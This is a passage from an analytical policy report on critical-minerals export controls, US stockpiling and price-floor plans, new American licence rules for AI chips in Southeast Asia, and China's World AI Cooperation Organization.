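American imports of gallium more than doubled in 2025, to about 25,000 kilograms, even though China banned direct sales to the United States for most of the year. Schnebele found that buyers paid roughly 30% more. China produces almost all primary gallium, so much of the imported metal probably left China before the ban or came through other countries.

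That leak helps explain why China's next rules still applied to the material after it left the country. Geopolitechs reviewed each of the announcements that MOFCOM issued on 9 October 2025. No. 57 added five rare earths to the seven that already required export licences. No. 56 covered the equipment and chemicals used to process rare earths, and No. 58 covered advanced batteries and the materials and machines used to make them.

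Announcement No. 61 went furthest. It required companies outside China to get a Chinese licence before shipping certain goods from one foreign country to another. It applied in three situations:

- **Chinese content.** The company made a listed product abroad, and Chinese rare earths accounted for 0.1% or more of its value. A magnet assembly worth $10,000 would need a licence if it contained $10 worth of them.
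- **Chinese know-how.** The company made the product abroad with Chinese technology for mining, refining, magnet-making or recycling, even if the ore came from somewhere else.
- **Chinese origin.** The listed material itself came from China, and the company was selling it on.

MOFCOM would normally reject applications to supply a foreign military or a company on China's control lists. It would review case by case applications involving logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, memory chips with 256 or more layers, and AI with potential military uses. The chip thresholds closely follow those in American controls on China, and the 0.1% rule copies Washington's claim to control foreign products with American parts. China's 0.1% threshold is far lower than the American ones, which are usually 10% or 25%.

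A companion rule, No. 62, may matter more to anyone trying to build a refinery. It required a licence to export rare-earth processing technology and defined "export" to include joint research, consulting and hiring. It also barred Chinese citizens from helping foreign rare-earth plants without permission. China had restricted some of this technology since 2023, but the new rule would have made it much harder to recruit people who know how to run a plant.

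In November 2025, after Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea, China suspended the October measures for one year. The first two parts of No. 61 were due to start on 1 December, so they never took effect. The April 2025 licensing requirements stayed in place, though Beijing began giving selected exporters general licences that cover repeated shipments, according to the USGS's *Rare Earths* (2026). Supplies recovered unevenly. *Can the US and its allies break China's grip on rare earths* (Seth, 2026) reported that Japan was still short in July 2026.

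The suspension was due to end in November 2026. On 9 November MOFCOM extended it by two months, to 10 January 2027, as part of a wider set of trade concessions while the two governments negotiated a longer deal, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). On 24 November it also extended the suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony, to 27 January. The ban on supplying the US military remains, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). A Chinese trade researcher told the paper that the extension showed "continued goodwill and flexibility".

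The short extension keeps pressure on the talks. A factory can build up a few months' stock in that time, but it can't find a new supplier.

Even suspended export controls affect prices. In spring 2026 gallium, dysprosium and terbium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China, and germanium almost three times as much, according to the IEA. A Chinese magnet or chip company therefore pays far less for these materials than a European one. China also restricts more exports when its own supplies are tight. In May 2026 it restricted exports of sulphuric acid, which refineries use to process copper, nickel and rare earths, after war in the Middle East cut off much of the sulphur used to make it.

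### The February ministerial and FORGE

On 4 February 2026, 55 foreign delegations came to the State Department for the first Critical Minerals Ministerial. The United States launched the Forum on Resource Geostrategic Engagement (FORGE) there. It also signed 13 bilateral frameworks and memoranda, according to CSIS's *Critical Minerals Ministerial Introduces New International Cooperation Strategy*.

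FORGE replaced the Minerals Security Partnership, which had worked since 2022 to find investors for individual mines and refineries. The partnership's members were mostly wealthy importing countries, including Japan, Germany and South Korea. All 17 reportedly accepted FORGE's broader mandate, under which they are to keep coordinating projects and also align policies such as export controls, investment screening, and environmental and labour standards. Attending the ministerial did not make a government a member of FORGE, so the figure of 55 does not show how many members it has.

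South Korea chaired FORGE until the end of June, when the United States took over. The State Department promised to "accelerate critical mineral projects" with its partners, as quoted in IANS's *US takes over from S. Korea as chair of 'FORGE'* (2026). Like Pax Silica, FORGE has no published treaty obliging members to buy from one another or to stop buying from China.

The older Group of Seven (G7) has moved in the same direction. At its June 2026 summit, leaders pledged to coordinate a response if anyone restricts access to critical minerals, according to Law360's *G7 Leaders Pledge To Secure Critical Mineral Supply Chains*. China has so far been able to license supplies country by country and company by company. In a crisis, a shared response could make it harder for China to reward one G7 member for staying out of a dispute with another.

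At the ministerial, Vice President JD Vance proposed a preferential trading bloc with enforceable rules, but CSIS found its design, enforcement, scope and timetable all undecided. *Project Vault, price floors and FORGE*, a guide from the consultancy FGS Global, overstates FORGE's progress by describing it as creating such a bloc. The closest thing to a first step was a US-Mexico action plan for "border-adjusted price floors", which the two governments gave themselves 60 days to develop. Canada signed no similar agreement. Its prime minister had recently cut the tariff on cars from the Chinese maker BYD, and relations with Washington were tense.

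### Project Vault

Project Vault's formal name is the US Strategic Critical Minerals Reserve. The Export-Import Bank of the United States (EXIM), a government agency that normally finances exports, approved a loan of up to $10 billion for the project, the largest in the bank's 92-year history. Private investors are to add about $2 billion, according to Mayer Brown's *Project Vault and the new US critical minerals playbook* (2026).

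Manufacturers choose what the US Strategic Critical Minerals Reserve holds, whereas most government stockpiles hold what officials think the country will need. A company states which mineral it wants, in what grade and quantity, and pays a fee for access. A commodity trading firm buys the material and the reserve stores it. If supplies fail, the company can draw on its share at a price set in advance. The IEA's *US Strategic Critical Minerals Reserve* (2026) says the first emphasis is on rare earths.

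Progress has been real but slow. In July the administration chose Brett Lambert, a former Pentagon official, to chair the effort (Stevenson, 2026, *Trump taps former Pentagon official to lead critical minerals stockpile*). In September the traders Glencore and Mercuria agreed to source $1 billion of minerals. Public money is behind much of this, although *Project Vault Moves from Concept to Execution* (Baskaran, 2026) describes it as the companies' own commitment. EXIM committed $500 million to finance Glencore's half, according to *Glencore to help build US minerals stockpile with $500M government financing* (Jamasmie, 2026).

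In mid-October Lambert said he would soon choose a first group of more than a dozen manufacturers and lend them up to $1 billion in total. He would not name them, though the announcement might list the minerals they wanted, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界 (*特朗普政府关键矿产储备计划迈出关键一步！首批美国制造商将获最高10亿美元贷款*, 2026).

*Project Vault*, an analysis from Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy, argues that the reserve's three aims conflict. The reserve is meant to provide an emergency stock, create a market for minerals that China dominates, and pool orders so that new mines and refineries outside China can get loans. Filling the emergency stock quickly means buying from China, which officials have said they will do, but those purchases do nothing for the new refineries. Buying from the new refineries costs more and takes longer.

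The problem is worse because all 60 minerals on the USGS list are eligible. A 60-day supply of copper alone would cost $4.9 billion, about 40% of the budget, and China does not control copper prices. The same money would buy a much longer supply of gallium or germanium. The IEA estimates that stockpiling the 11 riskiest materials would cost all countries other than the dominant supplier a combined total of less than $900 million a year.

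Defence contractors worry that the reserve will bid against them for scarce metal and push prices up. According to MiningMX, EXIM replied that the reserve is a "shock absorber for American manufacturers". Both could be right, because buying for a stockpile raises demand while it fills, and releasing metal in a shortage lowers prices. The contractors would bear the cost first, so it is important for EXIM to publish when it will buy and what would trigger a release. Three months after the launch, the Columbia analysis found no published sourcing rules or release triggers. Smaller suppliers also have reason to worry, since they are often the first to run short and the least able to pay the access fee.

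Partners get little from the reserve so far. Baskaran's *Project Vault* reports that EXIM's chairman, John Jovanovic, said the reserve was not meant to be "U.S.-only" and that allied finance ministers had shown strong interest. But the reserve starts with American manufacturers. EXIM's legal authority also expires on 31 December 2026 unless Congress renews it, which makes it hard to promise allies a place in the reserve.

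### How a price floor works

A stockpile helps a factory that runs short of minerals, but a new refinery faces the problem Helberg described, a collapse in prices once it opens. CSIS lists several operations hurt by low prices, including a cobalt mine in the United States and nickel operations in Australia and New Caledonia. In the week of the ministerial, Albemarle announced that it would close a lithium plant in Western Australia.

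A price floor is a guaranteed minimum price that keeps such a producer in business. If a government guarantees a refinery $110 a kilogram and the market price is $60, the refinery sells to its customers at $60 and the government pays it the other $50. On 1,000 tonnes, or a million kilograms, the government pays $50 million. It pays $20 million if the market price rises to $90, and nothing if the price rises above $110.

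These terms are close to those of a real contract. In July 2025 the Pentagon guaranteed MP Materials, which owns the Mountain Pass mine in California, $110 a kilogram for its NdPr for ten years, when the market price was roughly $60. It also bought $400 million of MP's preferred shares and guaranteed that all the magnets from a new plant would have buyers for ten years. In return, once that plant is running, the Pentagon will receive 30% of any amount by which the market price exceeds $110. The worked example leaves out this payment to the Pentagon, the share purchase and the magnet guarantee. The last two probably did as much as the price floor to persuade lenders.

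MP Materials made a record 917 tonnes of NdPr oxide in the first quarter of 2026, according to Charles Pitts in the trade journal Skillings. If the market price had been $60 a kilogram throughout the quarter, the price floor would have cost taxpayers about $46 million.

One government can afford such a price guarantee for one company, but this gets harder as the industry grows. S&P Global expects plants outside China to produce 27,000 tonnes of NdPr in 2028. Guaranteeing all of it on the same terms would cost $1.35 billion a year at a market price of $60 a kilogram, and China could raise that cost by cutting its prices. The IEA therefore recommends price guarantees for small markets with few viable projects, and suggests that companies compete for them.

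### Why a shared floor needs a shared tariff

Vance's proposal would move the cost from taxpayers to buyers. Members would agree on a reference price for each mineral at each stage of production, and a tariff would raise the price of any cheaper import to that level. At a reference price of $110, Chinese NdPr arriving at $60 would face a $50 tariff. If China cut its price to $40, the tariff would rise to $70, so the cut would not undercut refineries inside the bloc.

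Manufacturers then pay $110 whichever supplier they use. On 1,000 tonnes they pay $50 million more than before. The extra money goes to the refinery if they buy from one inside the bloc, and to the importing country's treasury if they still buy from China.

If the United States charges the tariff and Japan does not, a Japanese magnet maker can buy Chinese NdPr at $60 and sell its magnets in the United States for less than an American factory can. Rare earths make up about 40% of the cost of a magnet, according to the IEA, so paying $110 instead of $60 would raise the American factory's costs by about a third. Washington could respond with a tariff on Japanese magnets, but Japanese companies could then ship motors containing the magnets instead. A common tariff removes this advantage by applying to Chinese material entering any country in the bloc, and the reference prices for later stages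 of production are meant to stop cheap Chinese material from entering inside finished parts.

The United States is also too small a customer to support the new refineries alone. It uses 1.7% of the world's rare earths, 3.6% of its cobalt and 5.1% of its nickel, CSIS reports. It meets much of its demand by importing products that already contain these metals. A price floor that covered Japan, South Korea and Europe would apply to far more of the factories that buy the metals.

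Car buyers would barely notice the extra cost. It would fall most heavily on companies in the middle of the supply chain, such as magnet makers, and on exporters. A tariff protects a German motor manufacturer in Germany, but it doesn't help that manufacturer compete in Brazil against a Chinese rival that paid $60. The bloc would have to refund the tariff on exports or accept that some factories would lose business abroad.

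A tariff also raises the price a refinery receives without lowering its costs, as CSIS points out. American tariffs on imported equipment can even increase those costs. The price floor has to be high enough to cover the cost gap with China, or governments also have to subsidise construction.

Free riding could undo the arrangement even if every member kept to the rules. A country that stays out can keep buying cheap Chinese metal, and in a crisis it can still turn to refineries that the members' customers paid for. Members could discourage this by giving one another first claim on supplies in a shortage, which the G7 pledge could lead to. China could also offer general licences to governments that refuse to join. The April 2025 rules already allow this, and Beijing would lose almost nothing by doing it.

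### What has opened, and how long the rest will take

The two most important suppliers outside China were operating before FORGE existed. MP Materials used to export ore concentrate and now refines its own NdPr. Lynas, an Australian company, mines at Mount Weld and refines in Malaysia. It is the largest producer of separated rare earths outside China, according to Pitts.

Mountain Pass suggests how long it takes to set up refining. In 2017 MP Materials acquired the site, which already had an open mine and much of an older refinery, and it began producing separated NdPr there in 2023. In May 2026 its managers called separation of the heavier rare earths "imminent". These include dysprosium and terbium, whose export China has restricted by licence since April 2025. Construction of the Pentagon-backed magnet plant in Northlake, Texas, began only in 2026.

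Other projects have funding but are not yet producing. In June the Pentagon lent $500 million for a planned American rare-earth refinery, the Freedom Facility (Stutt, 2026, *Rare-earth refiner gets $500M loan from Pentagon to build ‘Freedom Facility’*). Korea Zinc plans a $7.4 billion refinery in Tennessee, in which the Pentagon will hold a 40% stake. The United States has produced no primary gallium since 1987. The US government has given $29.9 million for a demonstration plant in Louisiana that would recover gallium from industrial waste, and Alcoa plans a gallium refinery in Australia.

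Companies say that plants outside China will have the capacity to produce 58,000 tonnes of NdPr a year by 2028. S&P Global expects actual output to be less than half of that, because new plants take time to work properly and some will lack ore. Supply would then fall about 25,000 tonnes short of demand outside China. The IEA estimates that even by 2035, existing and announced projects would meet only about a quarter of the refining needs of countries outside China and less than a fifth of their magnet needs. It estimates that a full alternative to Chinese supply would require about $60 billion of investment over ten years. That is a large sum for a small industry, but modest compared with the value of the production that a complete cut-off would threaten.

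The gap widens at each stage after the mine, which matters to the countries with the ore. CSIS describes FORGE's ideal as a chain in which one country mines, another refines and a third makes the parts. If the refinery is always built outside the country with the ore, that repeats the old mistake the Atlantic Council warned about, with an American buyer in place of a Chinese one. The Pentagon's largest commitments so far are to plants in the United States. Exceptions include a rare-earth plant that MP Materials plans with the mining company Maaden in Saudi Arabia, which can offer cheap energy and its own capital.

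Vance's plan could steady producers' income if the reference price covered ore as well as refined metal. To build a refinery, they would still need loans, power supplies and a buyer willing to commit in advance to buying metal refined at home.

Some mining countries already restrict their own exports. The IEA found that cobalt prices rose by around 130% between January 2025 and April 2026, largely because the Democratic Republic of the Congo limited its exports. Zimbabwe has restricted lithium exports, and Mozambique has restricted graphite exports. To Washington, these restrictions look like another threat to supply, but a government whose country has exported unrefined ore for decades may reasonably see them as its only bargaining tool.

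Agreements between governments also don't resolve disputes with people who live near the mines. Chatham House's *Critical minerals need secure supply chains* (2026) reports that more than half of the world's critical minerals lie under or near Indigenous lands, and that protests have already interrupted production. A refinery in Texas or Malaysia that depends on one such mine could lose its supply even if China took no action.

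## The American AI exports programme and the rules on chips in Southeast Asia

Many of the governments that the United States approaches for minerals and data-centre sites want computing power in return. The US Commerce Department runs the American AI Exports Program, which helps companies sell complete AI systems abroad, while its export-control office, BIS, decides who needs a licence for advanced chips. In November 2026 BIS tightened the rules for Singapore, a founding member of Pax Silica, and four other countries.

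### What the exports programme offers

President Trump created the programme by executive order on 23 July 2025, the day he published his AI Action Plan. The order describes the product as a "full-stack" package, which has to include:

- chips, servers, data storage, networking and cloud services
- systems for preparing and labelling data
- AI models
- measures to keep the models secure
- applications for a particular use, such as health care or farming

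A health ministry could, in principle, get the servers, the model and a tool for reading X-rays in one deal instead of negotiating with each supplier.

Companies apply as a consortium. In their proposal, they name the countries they want to sell to, explain who will build, own and operate the data centres, and list the government help they want. They must also disclose how much of the hardware comes from American factories. The Commerce Department chooses among the proposals after consulting the State, Defense and Energy departments and the White House science office.

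The winners get priority for federal support. The order mentions loans, loan guarantees, equity investment, political risk insurance and money for feasibility studies. It also makes the secretary of state responsible for arranging diplomatic help, including work on foreign regulations that hold back American products. This support relies on existing agencies and budgets. The loans depend largely on EXIM, the bank behind Project Vault, and Congress still needs to renew EXIM's authority.

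The Commerce Department opened the programme in October 2025 by asking companies how it should work. In November 2025, outside the programme, it used ordinary export licensing to authorise G42, a company in the UAE, and Humain, in Saudi Arabia, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors. A rich government with good access to the White House can therefore get chips without the programme, so the programme's finance is likely to be worth more to poorer countries.

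The US government added volunteers to its AI export offer in February 2026, when it announced the Tech Corps at the New Delhi summit where India joined Pax Silica. The Tech Corps is part of the Peace Corps, the agency that sends American volunteers abroad. Its volunteers have technical training and help partner countries use American AI in public services. Countries need this help because a clinic, for example, gets little from a model if nobody there can connect it to the patient records. The programme also helps American companies keep the customers they win.

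The executive order requires every consortium to follow US export controls, so a package does not include permission to ship its chips. Those controls changed in November.

### Renting chips instead of buying them

For years, Chinese companies that could not legally import advanced Nvidia chips could rent time on them in other countries. BIS had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Shipping a chip to Malaysia was a legal export, and the regulations did not cover an engineer in Hangzhou logging in to use it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* called remote access "a path of least resistance" for companies trying to get around the limits on physical chips.

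On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over foreigners' use of controlled technology through the internet, as Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains. The November rule addresses such use indirectly, by regulating shipments and transfers of chips and making the need for a licence depend on who will use them.

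The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes two main licence requirements, one based on the data centre's customers and the other on its location.

The customer requirement applies worldwide. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length, in bits, of the numbers it processes.

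An Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, or a smaller number of newer chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800 chips, which have about the same score as the H100. The threshold is therefore a little over a third of the computing power used to train V3. A university group or a small start-up could stay below it, but a company training a large model probably could not.

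The rule counts together data centres that share work over a network, so operators can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer across several buildings. It also covers changes of use after the sale. If a Thai company buys chips to serve local banks and later rents them to a Chinese developer above the threshold, the change of use needs a licence. The usual exemption for foreign-made products with little American content does not apply, so an American chip in a Taiwanese server is still covered.

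The location requirement covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick found that these countries posed a "higher-than-normal risk" of chips being diverted (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Most buyers there now need a licence for advanced chips even if they have no Chinese customers. Qualifying companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the seller reports the transaction.

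| Where the chips are going | Licence needed under the November rule? |
|---|---|
| Malaysian-owned data centre in Malaysia, no Chinese customers | Yes, because of the country |
| Qualifying American-owned data centre in Malaysia, no Chinese customers | No, but the seller must report the transaction |
| Data centre in any country, renting above the threshold to Chinese companies | Yes, because of the customers |
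| Data centre in the Philippines, no Chinese customers | No new requirement |

The exclusion gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones. Microsoft can expand in Malaysia with less paperwork than a Malaysian competitor doing the same work for the same clients. The exclusion also affects the exports programme, because whether a consortium's chips need a licence can now depend on who will own the data centre. A government that wants a local company in charge, which is often the aim of digital sovereignty, would have more difficulty getting chips.

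### What operators must prove, and by when

Data centres that were already providing significant computing power to Chinese companies must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to continue. Those that don't "face future export restrictions", according to the rule's text as quoted by Morrison Foerster. Some shipments that were already on their way get a separate 30-day allowance. The rule also has an exception for commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos or products people see, so some Chinese consumer apps may be able to keep their computing capacity abroad.

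Operators and sellers have to investigate who is behind each customer, including "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by people in the restricted countries, according to the text Johnson quotes. This could be slow, because a customer may have an office in Singapore, a holding company in the Cayman Islands and a parent in Shenzhen, and only the parent determines whether the customer's usage counts towards the threshold. One executive told the Financial Times that there was no guidance on how to apply, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nvidia pauses server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries* (2026).

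BIS issued the measure as an interim final rule, which let it act before taking public comments. The comment period runs until 19 January 2027, about a month before the deadline for existing data centres. Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier data-centre arrangements "contestable". An operator may therefore worry that applying for a licence would amount to admitting that its earlier arrangements were illegal.

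### Megaspeed, the blacklist and the halted servers

The case closest to the new rule involves Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents out computing power. US authorities began investigating in 2024 whether it had routed restricted Nvidia chips to buyers in China. Investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own "no-sell" list the next month, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between the two companies.

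On 23 November 2026 BIS filed a rule adding Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, its trade blacklist. Anyone supplying them with items covered by US export regulations, including even ordinary parts and software, now needs a licence, which BIS will normally refuse. ChinaTechNews identifies one of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, as a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba.

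BIS acted because of "the significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved" in chip diversion, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). It did not accuse the companies of having diverted chips. Risk is a much lower standard than a court would apply. It lets BIS act before an investigation ends, but a company can lose its suppliers without anyone proving a violation. Liang (2026) reported in *Megaspeed on US blacklist* that the American and Singaporean investigations were still open on 24 November.

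Three of the listed companies are in Singapore and one is in Thailand. Bot Mutiny puts the other three in Malaysia, but Malaysia's trade ministry counts only two, Speedmatrix and MSFusion. The third is PT Megaspeed International, and "PT" is a prefix used by Indonesian companies.

Nvidia's response to the wider rule went beyond the seven blacklisted companies and affected whole countries. On 26 November the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Dell and Supermicro, which build the servers, then told buyers that Nvidia would not let their orders ship. The paper's three sources did not make clear whether the halt was a temporary measure while the companies worked out how to comply, according to a Reuters account in The Straits Times, *Nvidia halts server shipments to four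 South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026).

BIS had not ordered a halt, but a seller that breaks export rules risks heavy penalties and loses little by waiting a few weeks when demand for its chips exceeds supply. Customers with no connection to China also had to wait.

### How Malaysia and Singapore responded

Malaysia has the most to lose. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Mustaffa (2026) reported in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* that data centres and cloud computing brought in 123.5 billion ringgit in the first nine months of 2026 alone. Some planned projects rely on demand from Chinese companies, and Mustaffa found investors and lenders reassessing the risks.

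The government still chose to cooperate and told data centres to comply with the American rules. Its investment agency later advised every operator not to host, lease space to or serve the seven blacklisted companies (Faisal, 2026, *Malaysia Tells Data Centres to Shun Seven US-Blacklisted Firms*). The advice goes further than the listing requires, because it covers renting out floor space as well as supplying American goods.

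Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament on 1 December that Malaysia would accept a condition that chips made there by American companies could be exported only to the United States, but would not accept similar conditions on companies from other countries. He said Chinese companies must remain free to invest in Malaysia and make chips for their own markets, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026).

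Anwar's remarks were about chips leaving Malaysian factories, whereas the November rule covers chips arriving at data centres. The export condition seems to be part of Malaysia's wider trade negotiations with Washington. Anwar can therefore keep his promise to Chinese investors and still let BIS decide how much Nvidia computing power they may rent. He acknowledged Malaysia's weak position, saying it had "no other choice" if it wanted to advance its chip and electronics industries.

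Singapore's position is more awkward, because it had joined every stage of Pax Silica and still ended up on a list of risky destinations. The Philippines, which joined later and has a much smaller role in the chip trade, was not listed. Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration, which includes language on protecting sensitive technology, on 15 November, the same date as BIS's press release announcing the new chip rule. The Singaporean government replied the next day that it does "not condone companies using their association with Singapore to circumvent" other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*).

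### Do the controls undermine the sales pitch?

Critics of American policy can point to many reversals. In less than two years Washington dropped the Biden-era tiers, promoted exports, allowed some sales to China, temporarily cut foreign nationals off from Anthropic's newest models and then imposed new licence requirements on Southeast Asia. Such changes matter to buyers of a full-stack package because they have to rely on repairs, replacement chips and new models for perhaps ten years.

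Operators had reason to be confused even within 2026. In guidance dated 31 May, BIS (2026) reminded exporters that they needed licences for chips meant for Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world. But it also told bona fide data-centre operators that they did not have to stop ongoing activity if they otherwise followed the regulations. Less than six months later, some of these operators had 90 days to get a licence.

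It is also unclear who is responsible for the policy. In its November press release, BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, and promised to promote "the global adoption of American technology". Foreign buyers could reasonably be unsure which office to ask about next year's rules.

Supporters of the controls reply that without them, the exports programme would help the Chinese developers it is supposed to compete with. Chinese companies own only a small part of the world's AI computing power but can rent more abroad. If they could rent without limit, every new data centre in Malaysia might add to their capacity, and American loans could pay for part of it. This is a strong argument for the customer requirement, because selling chips to Malaysia does little to help the United States compete with China if a Chinese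 laboratory rents most of them.

Washington has weakened that argument by making it easier to sell chips to China directly. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) eased the review of licences for chips such as the H200. The Institute for Security and Technology warned that such sales would give China high-end chips it could not otherwise get and help it build better frontier models. Since November, a Malaysian data centre with no Chinese customers and a data centre in China have both needed a licence to import an H200, which is hard to explain to the Malaysian government.

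The location requirement also has a weaker justification than the customer requirement. Renting to Chinese companies above the threshold already needs a licence in every country, so the extra licences for five countries mainly guard against smuggling. Smuggling is a real concern, and Megaspeed shows why BIS is looking at the region. But BIS could have published a procedure and given honest operators time to use it before the requirement began. The lack of both caused much of the disruption in November.

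There is little evidence so far that buyers are turning away from American chips. Malaysia complied within days, which suggests that these chips are still very hard to replace. Eco-Business' *The US-China AI chip war* describes the region as facing two problems, choosing whose technology to build on and stopping restricted chips from being diverted. For now, Washington can make diversion urgent enough that governments put off choosing whose technology to use. The greater risk to American sales comes later, if Chinese suppliers can offer enough chips and buyers remember that American suppliers stopped deliveries.

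More restrictions may follow. In November, Wen (2026) reported in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* that American lawmakers were trying to add several export-control measures to the annual defence bill.

### The UAE's proposal to check the chips

The UAE has proposed a system for checking where advanced American chips are and who is using them. If Washington trusted the checks, it could license exports more freely. The UAE would benefit because the November rule also restored licence requirements for groups of countries that have long included most Gulf states. Commerce had already attached security and reporting conditions to G42's chips in 2025.

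Location is the easier half to check. A trusted server can send a chip a coded challenge and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within a 10-millisecond round trip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A chip that replies to a server in Kuala Lumpur that quickly cannot be in China. Someone who has moved the chip can delay the reply but can't make it arrive sooner than the distance allows. The method needs a secret key inside each chip so that another machine cannot reply in its place. In 2025, Nvidia developed software that estimates location from response times, and let customers decide whether to install it.

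To find out who is using the chips, an operator would have to identify each customer's ultimate parent and record how much computing power the customer rents. It would not need to inspect the customer's work, because the American threshold depends only on the quantity of computing power and the company's nationality. Even so, many customers would object to a foreign government seeing these business records. If the UAE kept them instead, Washington would have to trust it to report violations by its own companies, even though the UAE wants more chips.

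Shell companies are a problem for both parts of the system. A Chinese developer could rent chips in Abu Dhabi through a Dubai firm that hides its owner, and location checks would not detect this because the chips would not have moved.

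## The World AI Cooperation Organization and China's training offer

China was setting up the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which any state can apply to join, while the United States was deciding who could import its chips. WAICO has a founding treaty, a headquarters city and, by China's count, 38 founding members, but in early December 2026 it was still unclear whether the treaty had taken legal effect. China's offer of AI training to developing countries is older than WAICO and doesn't depend on it.

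### From a proposal to a signing ceremony

WAICO grew out of the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of principles that Xi Jinping proposed in 2023. Two of those principles helped lead to WAICO, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, an article from a European project that follows Chinese standards policy. They were that countries should respect national sovereignty in the use of AI, and that they should develop AI as a public good, within the United Nations (UN) framework, to narrow the gap between those that have it and those that don't. When Premier Li Qiang proposed the organization in July 2025, Foreign Ministry official Ma Zhaoxu said any willing government could join, Outlook Business reported.

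Xi raised the proposal himself on 1 November 2025 at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in South Korea. He wanted countries to cooperate through the organization on development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

Before July 2026, no government had formally announced that it would join the organization, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. In May, Basu (2026) found in *China's Pivot on Global AI* that developing countries had still not backed China's new institutions, although some used its AI products and attended its seminars.

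On 16 July, representatives of 29 states signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, and Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan each sent a deputy prime minister, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Xi announced the organization the next day, when he opened the World AI Conference. Many of the governments at the conference did not sign. Thailand's prime minister spoke there, for example, but Thailand is not a member.

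Eight more states signed at the end of the month. Brunei and Togo sent ministers to sign, and the other six had their embassies in Beijing do it, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). SESEC lists the resulting 37 members and counts Russia as part of Asia.

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July 2026 |
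|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
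| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

By November the Chinese government counted 38 founding members, according to a Foreign Ministry spokesman quoted in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026). He did not name the extra country.

Kazakhstan is the only country on the list that also belongs to Pax Silica. No member of the European Union or the G7 has signed, and neither has India. Seven of Southeast Asia's eleven states have signed. The list includes Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil, three of the five countries whose data centres came under the new American licence requirement in November. Washington did not give WAICO membership as a reason for the requirement.

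### What the founding agreement contains

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, went through the agreement article by article. It gives WAICO four purposes:

- developing AI that puts people first and is available to all
- expanding cooperation in an open and non-discriminatory environment
- making AI technology and services easier to get, so as to close the gap between countries
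- dealing jointly with AI's risks

WAICO may work only on civilian AI, so it has no role in military uses.

WAICO's functions are to match members that need AI products or services with members that can supply them, and to help countries build their own skills. It is also to align members' strategies, rules and technical standards, encourage joint research and open-source development, promote governance that fits with the UN's work, and cooperate with other international organizations.

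WAICO has only two main organs. A Council of all members makes decisions and elects a chairperson, with attention to geographical balance, and a Secretariat carries out the decisions. The Council can set up working groups and, according to SESEC, admit non-member states and intergovernmental organizations as observers.

The Council must first seek consensus. If it cannot reach consensus, a decision needs the votes of two thirds of the members present and voting, and at least two thirds of all members must attend. In an organization of 38, at least 26 governments would have to attend, and 18 votes could be enough. The rule does not give China a veto, so in principle the other members could outvote it.

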